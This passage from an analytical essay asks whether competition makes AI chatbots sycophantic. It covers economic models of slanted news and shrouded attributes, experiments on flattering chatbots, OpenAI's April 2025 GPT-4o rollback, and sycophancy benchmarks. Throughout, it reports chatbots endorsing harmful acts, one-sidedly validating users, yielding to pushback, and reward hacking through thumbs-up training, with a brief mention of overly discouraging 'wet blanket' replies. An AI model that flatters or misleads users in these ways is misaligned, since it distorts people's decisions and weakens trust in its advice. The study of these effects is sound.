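Economists have studied a similar problem in the news business, where readers may prefer stories that confirm what they already believe. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers dislike two things, news that contradicts their beliefs and news that is obviously slanted. Let b be what readers believe, d what the facts indicate, k the strength of their wish for confirmation and c the strength of their dislike of slant. A newspaper that wants to maximise its profit then reports

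d + k/(k + c) × (b − d)

If the facts point to 0, readers believe 10 and the two dislikes are equally strong, the paper reports 5. When all readers share the same belief, two competing papers both report 5, and competition only lowers the price. If readers wanted only accuracy, they would get unslanted news from either a monopolist or competing papers.

When readers disagree, competition makes each newspaper more slanted. If beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, a monopolist aims its slant at the middle. Two competing newspapers slant toward −1.5 and 1.5, beyond even their most extreme readers, because the more they differ, the more each can charge. *Competition and Ideological Diversity* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2014) offers some historical support. It found that American households in the early twentieth century preferred like-minded news and that newspapers used their politics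 to set themselves apart from competitors.

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, each newspaper becomes more slanted, but a reader who buys both can recover all the facts because the newspapers slant by leaving things out and each prints what the other omits. This resembles the pluralists' point that users can check one assistant against another.

The comparison is less encouraging for flattery, because people disagree about politics but most of them like to hear that their own plans are good. Two assistants that flatter the candle seller will both play down the rent. In the newspaper model, when two papers slant the same way, reading both tells you no more than reading the less slanted one. Assistants can also tailor the slant to each user, whereas a newspaper has to print one edition for many readers. To get around this, Goedecke has advised people to pretend that someone else wrote the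 work they want an assistant to judge, so that praising it no longer flatters them.

Competition is more likely to limit bias that comes from owners than bias that customers want. *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) examines three ways in which a larger number of independently owned outlets can limit bias. The drug companies in the previous section are an example, since each one's favouritism offsets the others'. If an AI company wanted its assistant to promote the company's own products, a rival would have a good reason to expose it, but the rival has less reason to remove flattery that its own users enjoy.

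### Why exposing flattery may not win users

A candid company could advertise that its competitors' assistants flatter people. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson use the example of hotels to explain why such a campaign can fail.

A room costs a hotel $100 to provide. Guests who don't think ahead also spend $20 on extras, such as parking and phone calls, that cost the hotel nothing. Competition therefore pushes the advertised price down to $80. A rival offers rooms for $100 with free extras and warns everyone about the first hotel's charges. Guests who hear the warning can still book the $80 room and avoid the extras, for example by bringing a mobile phone, at an inconvenience worth $10. Their total is $90, which is less than the rival's $100. The warning costs the first hotel money but brings the rival no guests,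 so no hotel gives it. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing."

Something similar could happen with assistants. Suppose flattery keeps unsuspecting users chatting, and the advertising revenue from those chats pays for a generous free service. A competitor that told a user about the flattery would help her but not gain her as a customer, because she could keep the free service, tell the assistant to be blunt and ignore its compliments.

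This depends on how easily she can avoid the harm. She can ignore compliments, but omissions are harder to spot. If telling the AI to be blunt removes the compliments but not the omissions, an informed user has a good reason to switch, and a candid company has a better reason to advertise. The hotel example therefore applies best to open praise, which is also the flattery that does the least damage once people know about it.

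### Advertising and subscriptions

Whether flattery is profitable depends partly on how a company earns its money. Suppose answering a message costs 1 cent, and a user sends 300 messages a month to a candid assistant or 400 to a flattering one. A company that earns 3 cents in advertising per message makes a monthly profit of $6 from her with the candid assistant and $8 with the flattering one.

A company that charges a flat $20 a month might make $17 per subscriber with a candid assistant but only $16 with a flattering one, because flattery leads to longer chats, which cost more to run. Flattery can still be more profitable if it persuades more people to renew. If 90 out of 100 subscribers would renew with a candid assistant, the company makes $1,530 a month from them. With a flattering assistant, it would need 96 to renew to make more than that. So a subscription company gains from flattery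 only if it keeps enough extra customers, while an advertising company gains from the longer chats alone. Charging by the message has much the same effect as advertising, and Anderson and colleagues count usage-based pricing among the incentives that favour continued interaction.

Ichihashi and Kim reach a similar conclusion about prices. In their model, platforms funded only by a fee that doesn't depend on attention make their services completely non-addictive. That isn't always better for users, who now have to pay. If two or more platforms compete for a fixed amount of attention that the user loses nothing by giving, the fees would hurt her more than the addictiveness of free services does. The result also assumes that subscribers can recognise a worse service. A subscriber who mistakes flattery for quality may well pay extra for it.

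Advertising can reduce quality even without competitors. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) studies a single platform that can both charge users and show them ads. As ads become more valuable, the platform wants to reach more people, including those who would pay very little. That makes it harder to charge others for high quality, so the platform invests less in quality. In one example, it eventually cuts quality to zero and gives the product away. When serving each user costs money, as it does with AI, quality rises and then falls as advertising revenue grows. A modest amount of advertising could therefore pay for a better free assistant.

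Competition can also limit advertising. In *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) model a company that decides, for each question, whether to show an ad with the answer. An ad brings in money immediately but makes the user less likely to come back. The company should show one only when the immediate revenue exceeds the long-term value of an ad-free answer, which includes the chance that the user will eventually subscribe. It should show fewer ads if users can easily switch to a competitor. In the simulations, heavy advertising raised revenue at first but later reduced the number of users and subscribers, and removing the ads did not fully undo the loss.

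Competition helps in this model because ads annoy people and drive them away. The model does not include flattery, but its logic suggests that competition could increase flattery even as it reduces ads. If flattery makes users more likely to return, a company has more reason to flatter them when they can switch easily, and more still when they might subscribe later.

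## Do people prefer flattering assistants, and what does flattery do to them?

Since 2025, several research teams have tested whether people prefer flattering chatbots and how flattery affects them, by giving some people a chatbot that sides with them and others one that doesn't. Their results seem to conflict. When people discussed their quarrels with friends and family with a chatbot, they preferred a flattering one to a critical one but were less willing to apologise after using it. When the subject was mostly money, an ordinary, mildly flattering chatbot made people's answers more accurate, and people liked a more flattering version slightly less.

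### How often chatbots side with people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots endorse what people have done or plan to do. They sent 3,027 requests for personal advice to 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. They compared the replies with what people had written in advice columns or on Reddit, and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

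The 49% figure is a difference in percentage points, although Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a model as "49 percent more likely" than a human to affirm someone's view, which reads as a ratio. Among replies that took a clear position, humans endorsed the user 39% of the time and the models averaged 87%, based on the figures for each model in the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). The models therefore endorsed users more than twice as often as humans did, a gap of 48 points. A rate 49% higher than the human one would be only 58%. According to Stanford Report (2026), the university's news service, the 49% covers both these requests and a set of Reddit quarrels. Humans had endorsed no one in those quarrels, so a ratio can't be calculated for them.

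These percentages leave out every reply that took no clear position, because neither the AI model that classified the replies nor the two students who checked its work could reliably tell implied approval from neutrality. Most replies fell into that group, and including them changes the picture:

| Source of advice | Endorsed the user's action | Objected to it | No clear position |
|---|---|---|---|
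| Humans | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| GPT‑4o | 19% | 2% | 79% |
| GPT‑5 | 39% | 4% | 57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18% | 5% | 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28% | 7% | 65% |

GPT‑4o and Claude endorsed users only somewhat more often than humans did, but they hardly ever objected. Some of that gap may arise because the humans were professional columnists and people who wrote popular Reddit comments, who are probably blunter than a friend would be.

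The Reddit quarrels came from a forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues picked 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models had only two verdicts to choose from, so random guessing would have given about the same result. And because every verdict had gone against the poster, any mistake counted as siding with the user.

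The models' replies to 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying about having sent some documents, are harder to dismiss. When the models took a clear position, they endorsed the act 47% of the time on average, with a range from 22% to 71%. The tests ran between March and August 2025, and companies have since replaced the models.

### What one conversation did

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum. In one dispute, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Some participants read a reply that took the man's side, and others read one that agreed with the forum's verdict against him. They then wrote to the other person and rated how right they had been.

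In the third experiment, people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a quarrel from their own lives. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. They told both to be polite and empathetic.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on a scale from 1 to 7, with the flattering replies than with the critical ones.

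| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The replies also affected participants' letters to the other person. Among those who had read critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies.

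People still rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality and trusted their source 6–9% more. They were also 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions in the two experiments for which the researchers give a percentage.

Tone mattered much less than the verdict. In one experiment, rewriting the replies in the voice of a close friend had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In another, participants who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but flattery affected them just as much.

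It is less clear whether people noticed the flattery. According to Fortune (2026), participants rated flattering and critical replies as about equally objective. In the preprint, 7% of people with the flattering chatbot and 8% of those with the critical one mentioned objectivity or fairness unprompted when they described it. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, thinks people can recognise flattery but don't realise that it is making them more self-centred. Similar ratings are fairly weak evidence that people were fooled, because each reply argued for one side, and someone who found neither especially objective would also have rated them alike.

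The bigger weakness is that nobody in these experiments got neutral advice or no advice. In the third experiment, people's average rating of how much they felt in the right was about 5.2 after the flattering chatbot and 4.2 after the critical one. Without a baseline, we can't tell how much of that gap came from flattery raising the rating and how much came from criticism lowering it. The researchers left out a neutral version because people tended to read "neutral" replies as approval.

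We also don't know who was at fault in the real quarrels. The researchers asked for ambiguous ones, so some participants may not have owed an apology, yet the critical chatbot would still have told them they were wrong. The imagined disputes are stronger evidence that the effect is harmful, although participants had nothing at stake in them.

### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

A later set of experiments did include a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,364 American adults for a three-week study. One group used no chatbot. Participants in the other groups each had 12 conversations with a chatbot that affirmed their views, challenged them, or set out several perspectives without taking sides. The user was typically considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep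 or dropping a friend, so agreeing could mean giving bad advice.

Compared with the neutral group, people who used the flattering chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. They were also more inclined to act on the advice. By the end they were nearly as likely to turn to the chatbot for personal advice as to friends and family.

People who used the flattering chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people, averaging 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They did not spend less time with others. The researchers attribute the lower satisfaction to the chatbot raising the standard by which people judged those interactions. In the neutral group, people felt better understood by other humans than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the flattering group, the difference was only 0.13 points.

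These effects are small, around a fifth of a standard deviation, and self-reported. The flattering chatbot did not make people more certain of their views or less humble about what they knew than the neutral one did. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did.

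Ibrahim and colleagues had another 500 participants talk briefly with each of the three chatbots, without being told which was which, and then pick the one they would most like to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

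This comparison may exaggerate the appeal of flattery a little. The neutral chatbot used a second model to strip affirming language from each reply, which could have left the replies sounding colder. Participants also exchanged only three messages with each chatbot before choosing.

Braden Hall and William Hart had 438 people each discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or a popular model with no special instructions. The experiment appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Lee (2026) describes the results in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article whose title means roughly "it is people who choose the AI that agrees".

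People enjoyed the validating chatbot more than the challenging one and were more eager to use it again. With the challenging chatbot, they felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. But they may have felt they learned more without doing so, and they may have written more only because they were defending themselves. The more informative result is that the unmodified model scored close to the validating chatbot on attraction, enjoyment and depth of thought. At least one popular assistant was therefore already giving people roughly the same experience as a flatterer.

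### How agreement can create false confidence

A chatbot can mislead people without praising them or saying anything false. Conlon and Schwardmann note that, in a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, AI may strengthen confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks. Players learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule and try to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guess "even numbers going up by two" and try 8, 10, 12, which also fits. The rule is only that the numbers increase, so tests like this never expose the mistake.

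In a recent version of a rule-discovery task, 557 people received different kinds of feedback from AI agents as they tried to find a rule. An unmodified model made people less likely to find the rule and more confident in their wrong answers, about as much as a model instructed to be sycophantic. When the examples were drawn at random from the true rule, people discovered it about five times as often.

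The accompanying mathematical argument is that even a perfectly logical person would be misled in this way. Suppose 10 sets of numbers fit a woman's guess at a rule and 100 fit the true rule, including those 10. She starts out thinking the two rules equally likely and assumes that the examples are drawn at random from whichever is right. Each of those 10 sets then has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing if her guess is right, but 1 in 100 if the broader rule is. After seeing one she is 91% sure of her guess, and after two she is 99% sure. But the examples are no evidence for her guess, because the chatbot chose them to fit it and would have shown her the same ones whichever rule was true.

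The puzzle is harder than most ordinary situations because supporting examples are useless in it. In ordinary life they often carry some information, and a user can ask for objections. But the puzzle does show why reading more answers from an agreeable assistant may not help someone discover that she is wrong.

People may also mistake agreement for fairness. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments on political topics by Steve Rathje and colleagues. Participants saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed as highly biased. They also rated themselves further above average on desirable traits after talking to an agreeable chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for similarly inflated self-ratings after three weeks of personal advice and found no significant effect.

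If the political result holds more widely, users could mistake an assistant's honesty for prejudice, which would hurt a company that wants to compete on candour. But the models in those experiments had instructions to agree or disagree. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models had no effect on participants' political attitudes.

### When advice outweighed flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann are more optimistic, and their experiment has the comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked. Each of their 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30. These included how much of $3 to share with a stranger, how to divide money between a savings account and a stock fund, and how much tax an imaginary person owed. For each decision, people first said which way they were leaning. They then either chose straight away or talked to a chatbot for a few minutes first. Some chatbots were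 set up to resemble an ordinary assistant, while others had an extra instruction to help people feel confident about their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it moved people away from that leaning. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. A conversation with the chatbot moved each side about a tenth of a standard deviation toward the other, narrowing the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. Of 249 specialist researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

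A chatbot that mostly agrees with someone can still change their mind. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest this happens because people tend to have already thought of the reasons on their own side. Suppose a chatbot gives a user six reasons for a choice she favors and four against, and she had already considered five of the six but only one of the four. She hears one new reason for the choice and three new reasons against it. Conlon and Schwardmann add that people may also discount an assistant's enthusiasm, as they do an advertisement's.

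Narrowing the gap is not an improvement in itself, since someone who meant to be generous to a stranger may have had no reason to reconsider. But where a correct answer existed, as in the tax question, people's errors also shrank by 0.12 standard deviations, so the chatbot seems to have given them useful information.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and most of the moderating effect disappeared. People's choices ended up no further apart than if they had not used a chatbot, so on this measure they lost the benefit of the ordinary version but were no worse off than with no advice. The sycophantic chatbot also made people more certain of their answers than the ordinary one did, while apparently reducing their errors by less.

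The selection of arguments predicted these effects better than agreement did, and flattering language predicted them least. This fits the finding that a friendly tone did not change people's view of their quarrels. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes how researchers at MIT are now varying content and tone separately. The researchers suspect that reassuring language might help some people, such as a new employee who lacks confidence, as long as the facts stay the same.

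After each conversation, participants rated it and said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task. Their answers had a small chance of determining which one they got, so they had some reason to answer honestly. On five-point scales, the more sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment. The share who wanted it again was 1.5 percentage points lower, from an average of 65%, though that difference could be due to chance.

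The underlying model made a bigger difference. People were 5.6 points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT‑5.2 instead of the older GPT‑4o. For tasks like these, a company would gain more users by improving its assistant than by making it more flattering.

### Why the results differ

The experiments on preference used different rivals for the flattering chatbot, and this explains a good deal.

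| Experiment | Subject | Rival to the flattering chatbot | Which people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Quarrels | A critical chatbot | The flattering one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal advice | Neutral and challenging chatbots | The flattering one |
| Hall and Hart, as described by Lee | Relationships | A challenging chatbot | The flattering one |
| Hall and Hart, as described by Lee | Relationships | An ordinary chatbot | About equal |
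| Conlon and Schwardmann | Mostly economic decisions | An ordinary chatbot | The ordinary one, slightly |

All these results fit Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that people like a moderate amount of flattery and that current products already supply about that much.

The subject matter could also explain the difference. A person wants the right number when working out a tax bill but may want an ally after a row with her sister. No experiment here tested the full range from criticism to heavy flattery on both kinds of question, so we can't tell how much each explanation contributes. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could do more harm where people's identity or self-image is involved, but few of their 30 tasks involved either.

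The evidence on harm depends even more on the comparison. Flattery looks most harmful when compared with criticism. It looks much less harmful when compared with a neutral chatbot, as the experiment with 1,099 people suggests, though that experiment measured blame and perspective-taking instead of willingness to apologise. In economic decisions, even the strong version had no significant effect on choices compared with no chatbot.

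The right comparison depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot at all should compare it with having no advice or asking a friend. A company choosing its assistant's personality, or anyone judging whether competition serves users, should compare flattery with the best alternative the company could offer. By that standard, a flattering assistant can serve people poorly even if it leaves them no worse off than before.

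But the critical chatbot in the live quarrels isn't the right alternative to flattery either, because it took the other side whatever the person had done. A candid adviser would support people who were in the right. The critical replies to the imagined disputes are closer to candid advice, because the forum's readers had reached the same verdict.

Most of the experiments lasted minutes, and the longest lasted three weeks. In the longest, people felt increasingly understood by the flattering chatbot, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Their mood after each session and their certainty did not rise. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects on relationships would grow or level off over months, and they expect memory to make an assistant's apparent understanding more compelling.

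### Would flattery keep customers?

People who say after one conversation that they would come back may not do so. The three-week experiment offers a small test of this, because participants could drop out. About 84% of those given a chatbot completed all 12 sessions, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly between the flattering, neutral and challenging versions. If flattery strongly encouraged people to keep using a chatbot, more of them should have stayed with the flattering version. But the researchers paid everyone for taking part, with a bonus for finishing, so people had a reason to stay with a chatbot they didn't enjoy. A company could learn more by running an A/B test of a less flattering assistant for several months and counting renewals.

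For now, the choice experiment is the closest thing to a market. The share who chose flattery, 54.6%, is close to the 60% in the earlier example, where a third company could gain by being candid. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so support for flattery could be barely above half. But the other 45% split between the neutral and challenging chatbots. If a company offered only the challenging one, some people who chose the neutral one might prefer a flattering one.

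Critics of competition are not much reassured by the small preference against extra flattery, because a company that flattered less than its rivals would still risk losing users who come for personal advice. Defenders can reply that people use the same assistant for work, where they reward accuracy, and that nearly half of the people offered a choice about personal advice rejected flattery.

A company doesn't have to choose one level of flattery for every topic, though. Its assistant can be candid about a tax bill and flattering about a quarrel. Users would like both answers, but the flattering one would serve them worse. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of tens of thousands of real conversations, which found that sycophancy was most common in relationship advice. Competition may not be the reason, since users can also push an assistant to take their side. But relationship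 advice is where people in these experiments liked flattery most, and where the evidence that it harms them is strongest.

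## Have companies become more flattering as they compete?

The experiments show what people like, but not how companies respond. If competition rewards flattery, newer models should flatter more than older ones, and a company that cuts back on flattery should lose users. We now have enough evidence to check both predictions roughly, starting with a well-documented mistake at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's update of April 2025

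By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT‑4o that focused on personality and helpfulness. The one that went wrong reached ChatGPT's users on April 24 and 25. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

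Before launch, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Some staff who tried the model said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody specifically reported sycophancy.

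OpenAI had to weigh good numbers against a few people's unease. It relied on the numbers and launched, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

Besides gushing, the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend and began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28. The many public complaints also mattered, and OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up."

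People in a test liked a model that the public then objected to. OpenAI says its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show the problem in enough detail. One possible reason for the difference is that average approval can rise while a few answers get much worse. Suppose the share of rated answers with a thumbs-up rises from 70% to 74%, but one user in 200 gets a reply bad enough to show to other people. A test with 10,000 users would include 50 such people, most of whom would say nothing. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so 2.5 million of them would get such a reply, and some would post screenshots.

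### Was competition to blame?

The episode strongly supports part of the critics' argument. Users clicked thumbs-up on responses that pleased them, and OpenAI trained the assistant on those clicks. The A/B test OpenAI used in deciding whether to launch was supposed to catch mistakes made in training, but it relied partly on the same thumbs-up clicks, so it was likely to repeat the mistake.

The evidence about rivalry is much weaker. OpenAI does not mention competitors in its explanation, and a monopolist training on the same clicks could have produced the same model. Competition may have made the company more eager to release something that users seemed to like. Nothing in OpenAI's account confirms this, though the company would have little reason to volunteer it.

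OpenAI began withdrawing this version four days after the rollout started. That doesn't fit easily with a simple race toward flattery, in which a company would keep a version that users rated highly, at least until a rival did something better. In the earlier example with two companies and 100 users, this happens when a company loses more from complaints and bad press than it gains from flattery.

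But public complaints only work on flattery that people notice. Anyone can screenshot an absurd compliment, but people can't complain that an answer is one-sided unless they know what it left out. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment by Steve Rathje and co-authors that tested validating language and one-sided facts separately. Validating language mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. Complaints could therefore remove an assistant's most embarrassing compliments but leave the one-sided answers, which do more to change people's minds.

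The rollback also restored an earlier, nonzero level of sycophancy. GPT‑4o was one of the two models used in Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot, which was measurably sycophantic.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let more volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle changes. It also said that problems with a model's personality could now block a launch even if the A/B tests looked good. This commitment matters most here because it lets staff overrule measures of user approval. OpenAI had also noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than a year earlier, so the same degree of flattery could now do more damage.

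### When users missed GPT‑4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT‑5, which included changes meant to reduce sycophancy, and removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model lacked the warmth they liked in GPT‑4o, and within days OpenAI restored the older model for paying subscribers.

This is closer to what critics of competition predict. A company tried to make its assistant less flattering, customers objected, and the company partly gave in. The concession was partial because GPT‑5 remained the default, so people who did nothing kept the new model.

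The complaints do not show that people wanted flattery. The warm reply to the candle seller gave her the same advice as the blunt one, and someone who missed GPT‑4o may have wanted that kind of warmth. Others may have objected mainly to losing a familiar product without warning. The complaints also do not show how many people would have left, because a small group of devoted users can post many complaints, and some of them would have stayed anyway.

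It may be hard to make an assistant warmer without also making it more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited by Ye and colleagues, found that training models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic. A company that responds to demand for a warmer assistant could therefore accidentally produce a more flattering one, much as OpenAI did in April.

GPT‑5 may not even have been less sycophantic in the way that matters most for personal advice. Ye and colleagues note that it remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a test built around open-ended requests for advice. In the figures from Cheng and colleagues described earlier, GPT‑5 endorsed users about twice as often as GPT‑4o did, but it also took a clear position more often. Among replies that took a clear position, both models endorsed the user about 91% of the time. Some users may therefore have lost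 the tone they liked, while the model remained just as likely to side with them when it took a position.

OpenAI then offered more choice. The eight personalities Simo described in November 2025 let people pick a warmer or blunter manner without forcing it on everyone else. This reduces the pressure on the default to suit everyone, but OpenAI still has to decide how candid the default should be.

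### A survey of 54 models

Both episodes concern one company. Conlon and Schwardmann offer the broadest evidence about the rest of the industry. In addition to the two models in their experiment, they compared 54 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral AI, Alibaba and xAI.

The researchers sent each model 60 opening messages, two for each of the 30 decisions in the experiment. In one pair, for example, a user has $3 and can give some of it to a stranger, and is leaning toward giving a substantial amount in one message and little or nothing in the other. Every model had the same instructions, which asked for a friendly conversation and replies of around two sentences. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then identified the considerations in each first reply and counted how many supported the user's leaning.

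Because the messages are matched, a model that always argued for generosity would support one user and oppose the other, so its average score would be about 50%. A score above 50% means the model adjusted its arguments to suit the person asking.

All 54 models scored above 50%. On average, each also agreed with users more than it disagreed, and flattered them more than it criticised them. But the ordinary chatbot in the experiment was, if anything, relatively flattering, since 35 of the 54 models were less sycophantic than it was.

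The first few models released were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. Since 2024 the scores have drifted up slightly, but the trend is not statistically significant (p = 0.136). If there were no real trend, chance would produce one at least this strong about one time in seven. A slow increase is still possible. If the drift is real and continues, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the experiment's deliberately flattering chatbot.

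That chatbot's instructions differed from the ordinary chatbot's by a single sentence, which was enough to make it more sycophantic than all 54 models. Companies could therefore make their assistants much more flattering quickly and at almost no cost, but they have not done so. This is hard to explain if they are competing to flatter as much as possible.

If companies are settling on the moderate amount of flattery that users may prefer, sycophancy should rise at first and then stay flat. The survey's results look a little like this, although there are few early models and they differ from later ones in many other ways. The trend could also be flat because competition has no effect on sycophancy.

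The experiment gives some reason to think that users aren't pushing companies much further toward flattery. Participants were more likely to say they wanted to discuss a decision with a chatbot if it was complex or had a correct answer, and less likely if it was a moral one. People who used AI at least weekly were also less likely than others to become more set in their original leaning after a conversation, which is mildly reassuring if they are the customers companies most want to keep.

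### What the survey leaves out

Some of the survey's limitations come from its scoring. In about a quarter of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 found no considerations on either side, and Conlon and Schwardmann counted these as 50%, which pulls the scores toward the middle. A model that averaged 66% when it did give reasons would score about 62% overall, so differences between models may be larger than they look. Using a model as the judge is less worrying, since its ratings of the experiment's conversations correlated strongly with those of human assistants.

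A bigger limitation is that the survey covers only first replies. These are a reasonable guide to what follows, because the chatbot did less to moderate people's choices on decisions where first replies were more supportive. But sycophancy can build up during a conversation. In the experiment, the ordinary chatbot's first reply was 23 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration if it suited the user's leaning. Over whole conversations, the gap was 29 points. The users' own messages may account for some of the increase, and the deliberately flattering chatbot's gap fell from 66 points to 59.

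Ye and colleagues describe a related pattern in which a model gradually softens a correct assessment as the user keeps pushing, though no single reply is a clear reversal. A survey of first replies can't detect this or show how a model responds to objections. Rozado had a simulated user object to the model's first answer and found that newer models tended to flatter more.

The survey also tests models more than products. Apart from some replies collected from ChatGPT itself as a check, the researchers queried the models directly, using their own instructions. An assistant people use at home may have a different system prompt, a personality the user has chosen and months of memories. The survey includes xAI's models, for instance, but not the flirtatious companions that worried Goedecke. If companies are racing to flatter anywhere, companion products are a likely place, because people use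 them for the relationship itself.

Finally, the average weights all 54 models equally, regardless of how many people use them. It could stay flat while the most popular assistants became more flattering and little-used ones became less so.

### Why rankings of models disagree

Tests of which company's assistant flatters least have produced contradictory results. Ye and colleagues point out that SycEval ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic of the models it covers, while ELEPHANT ranks Gemini as the least.

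SycEval tests whether a model abandons its answer when the user disputes it. ELEPHANT instead uses requests for advice to test whether the model validates the user, avoids being direct, accepts the user's framing of the situation or endorses questionable conduct. It compares the model's replies with what people wrote.

The same assistant could easily do badly on SycEval and well on ELEPHANT. Suppose the candle seller pays $8 to make a candle and sells it for $10. The assistant correctly tells her that her profit margin is 20%. She insists that it is 25%, because she has divided by the cost instead of the price. The assistant apologises and agrees, which would lower its score on SycEval. She then asks whether to quit her job, and it tells her plainly that she can't afford to, which would raise its score on ELEPHANT.

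Atwell and co-authors, whose work Ye and colleagues summarise, propose a third standard based on whether a model moves toward the user's view by more than the evidence justifies. This standard recognises that users are sometimes right and that a good adviser should then change its mind. But it is difficult to decide how far a perfectly rational adviser would have moved.

Models from the same company may also behave very differently, so a company's name can be misleading. Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100*, a leaderboard from April 2026, lists a sycophancy rate of 58 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 16 for Llama 4 Scout. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scores 68 and Gemini 3 Pro 53.

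The same leaderboard is one of the few sources that suggest an increase over time at OpenAI, with scores of 34 for GPT‑4o, 48 for GPT‑4.1 and 53 for GPT‑5.2. If, as the title suggests, each score comes from 100 test cases, its margin of error is about ten points. The gap between GPT‑4.1 and GPT‑5.2 could then easily be chance, but the gap between GPT‑4o and GPT‑5.2 probably isn't. However, Wizwand collects results from elsewhere, and three models on one test are weak evidence of a trend, especially when two closely related models can differ by 42 points.

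### What companies report about newer models

Companies' own tests are more favourable. According to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), a short assessment on a personal website, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI both gave their improvements to all users, not just businesses. When Goedecke compared o3 with GPT‑4o, he suspected roughly that professional customers were getting candour while everyone else was getting flattery. If the assessment is right, the two companies are not dividing their users this way.

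The improvement seems to have continued. In June 2026, Anthropic said Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, its term for replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes how the company tests for sycophancy, which here means excessive, unprompted praise, agreement or apology. The two are versions of the same model with different safeguards. In about 4,100 sessions, one AI model simulated scenarios from a largely handwritten list and played the user. Another read the transcripts and scored them for several dozen kinds of behaviour, including sycophancy.

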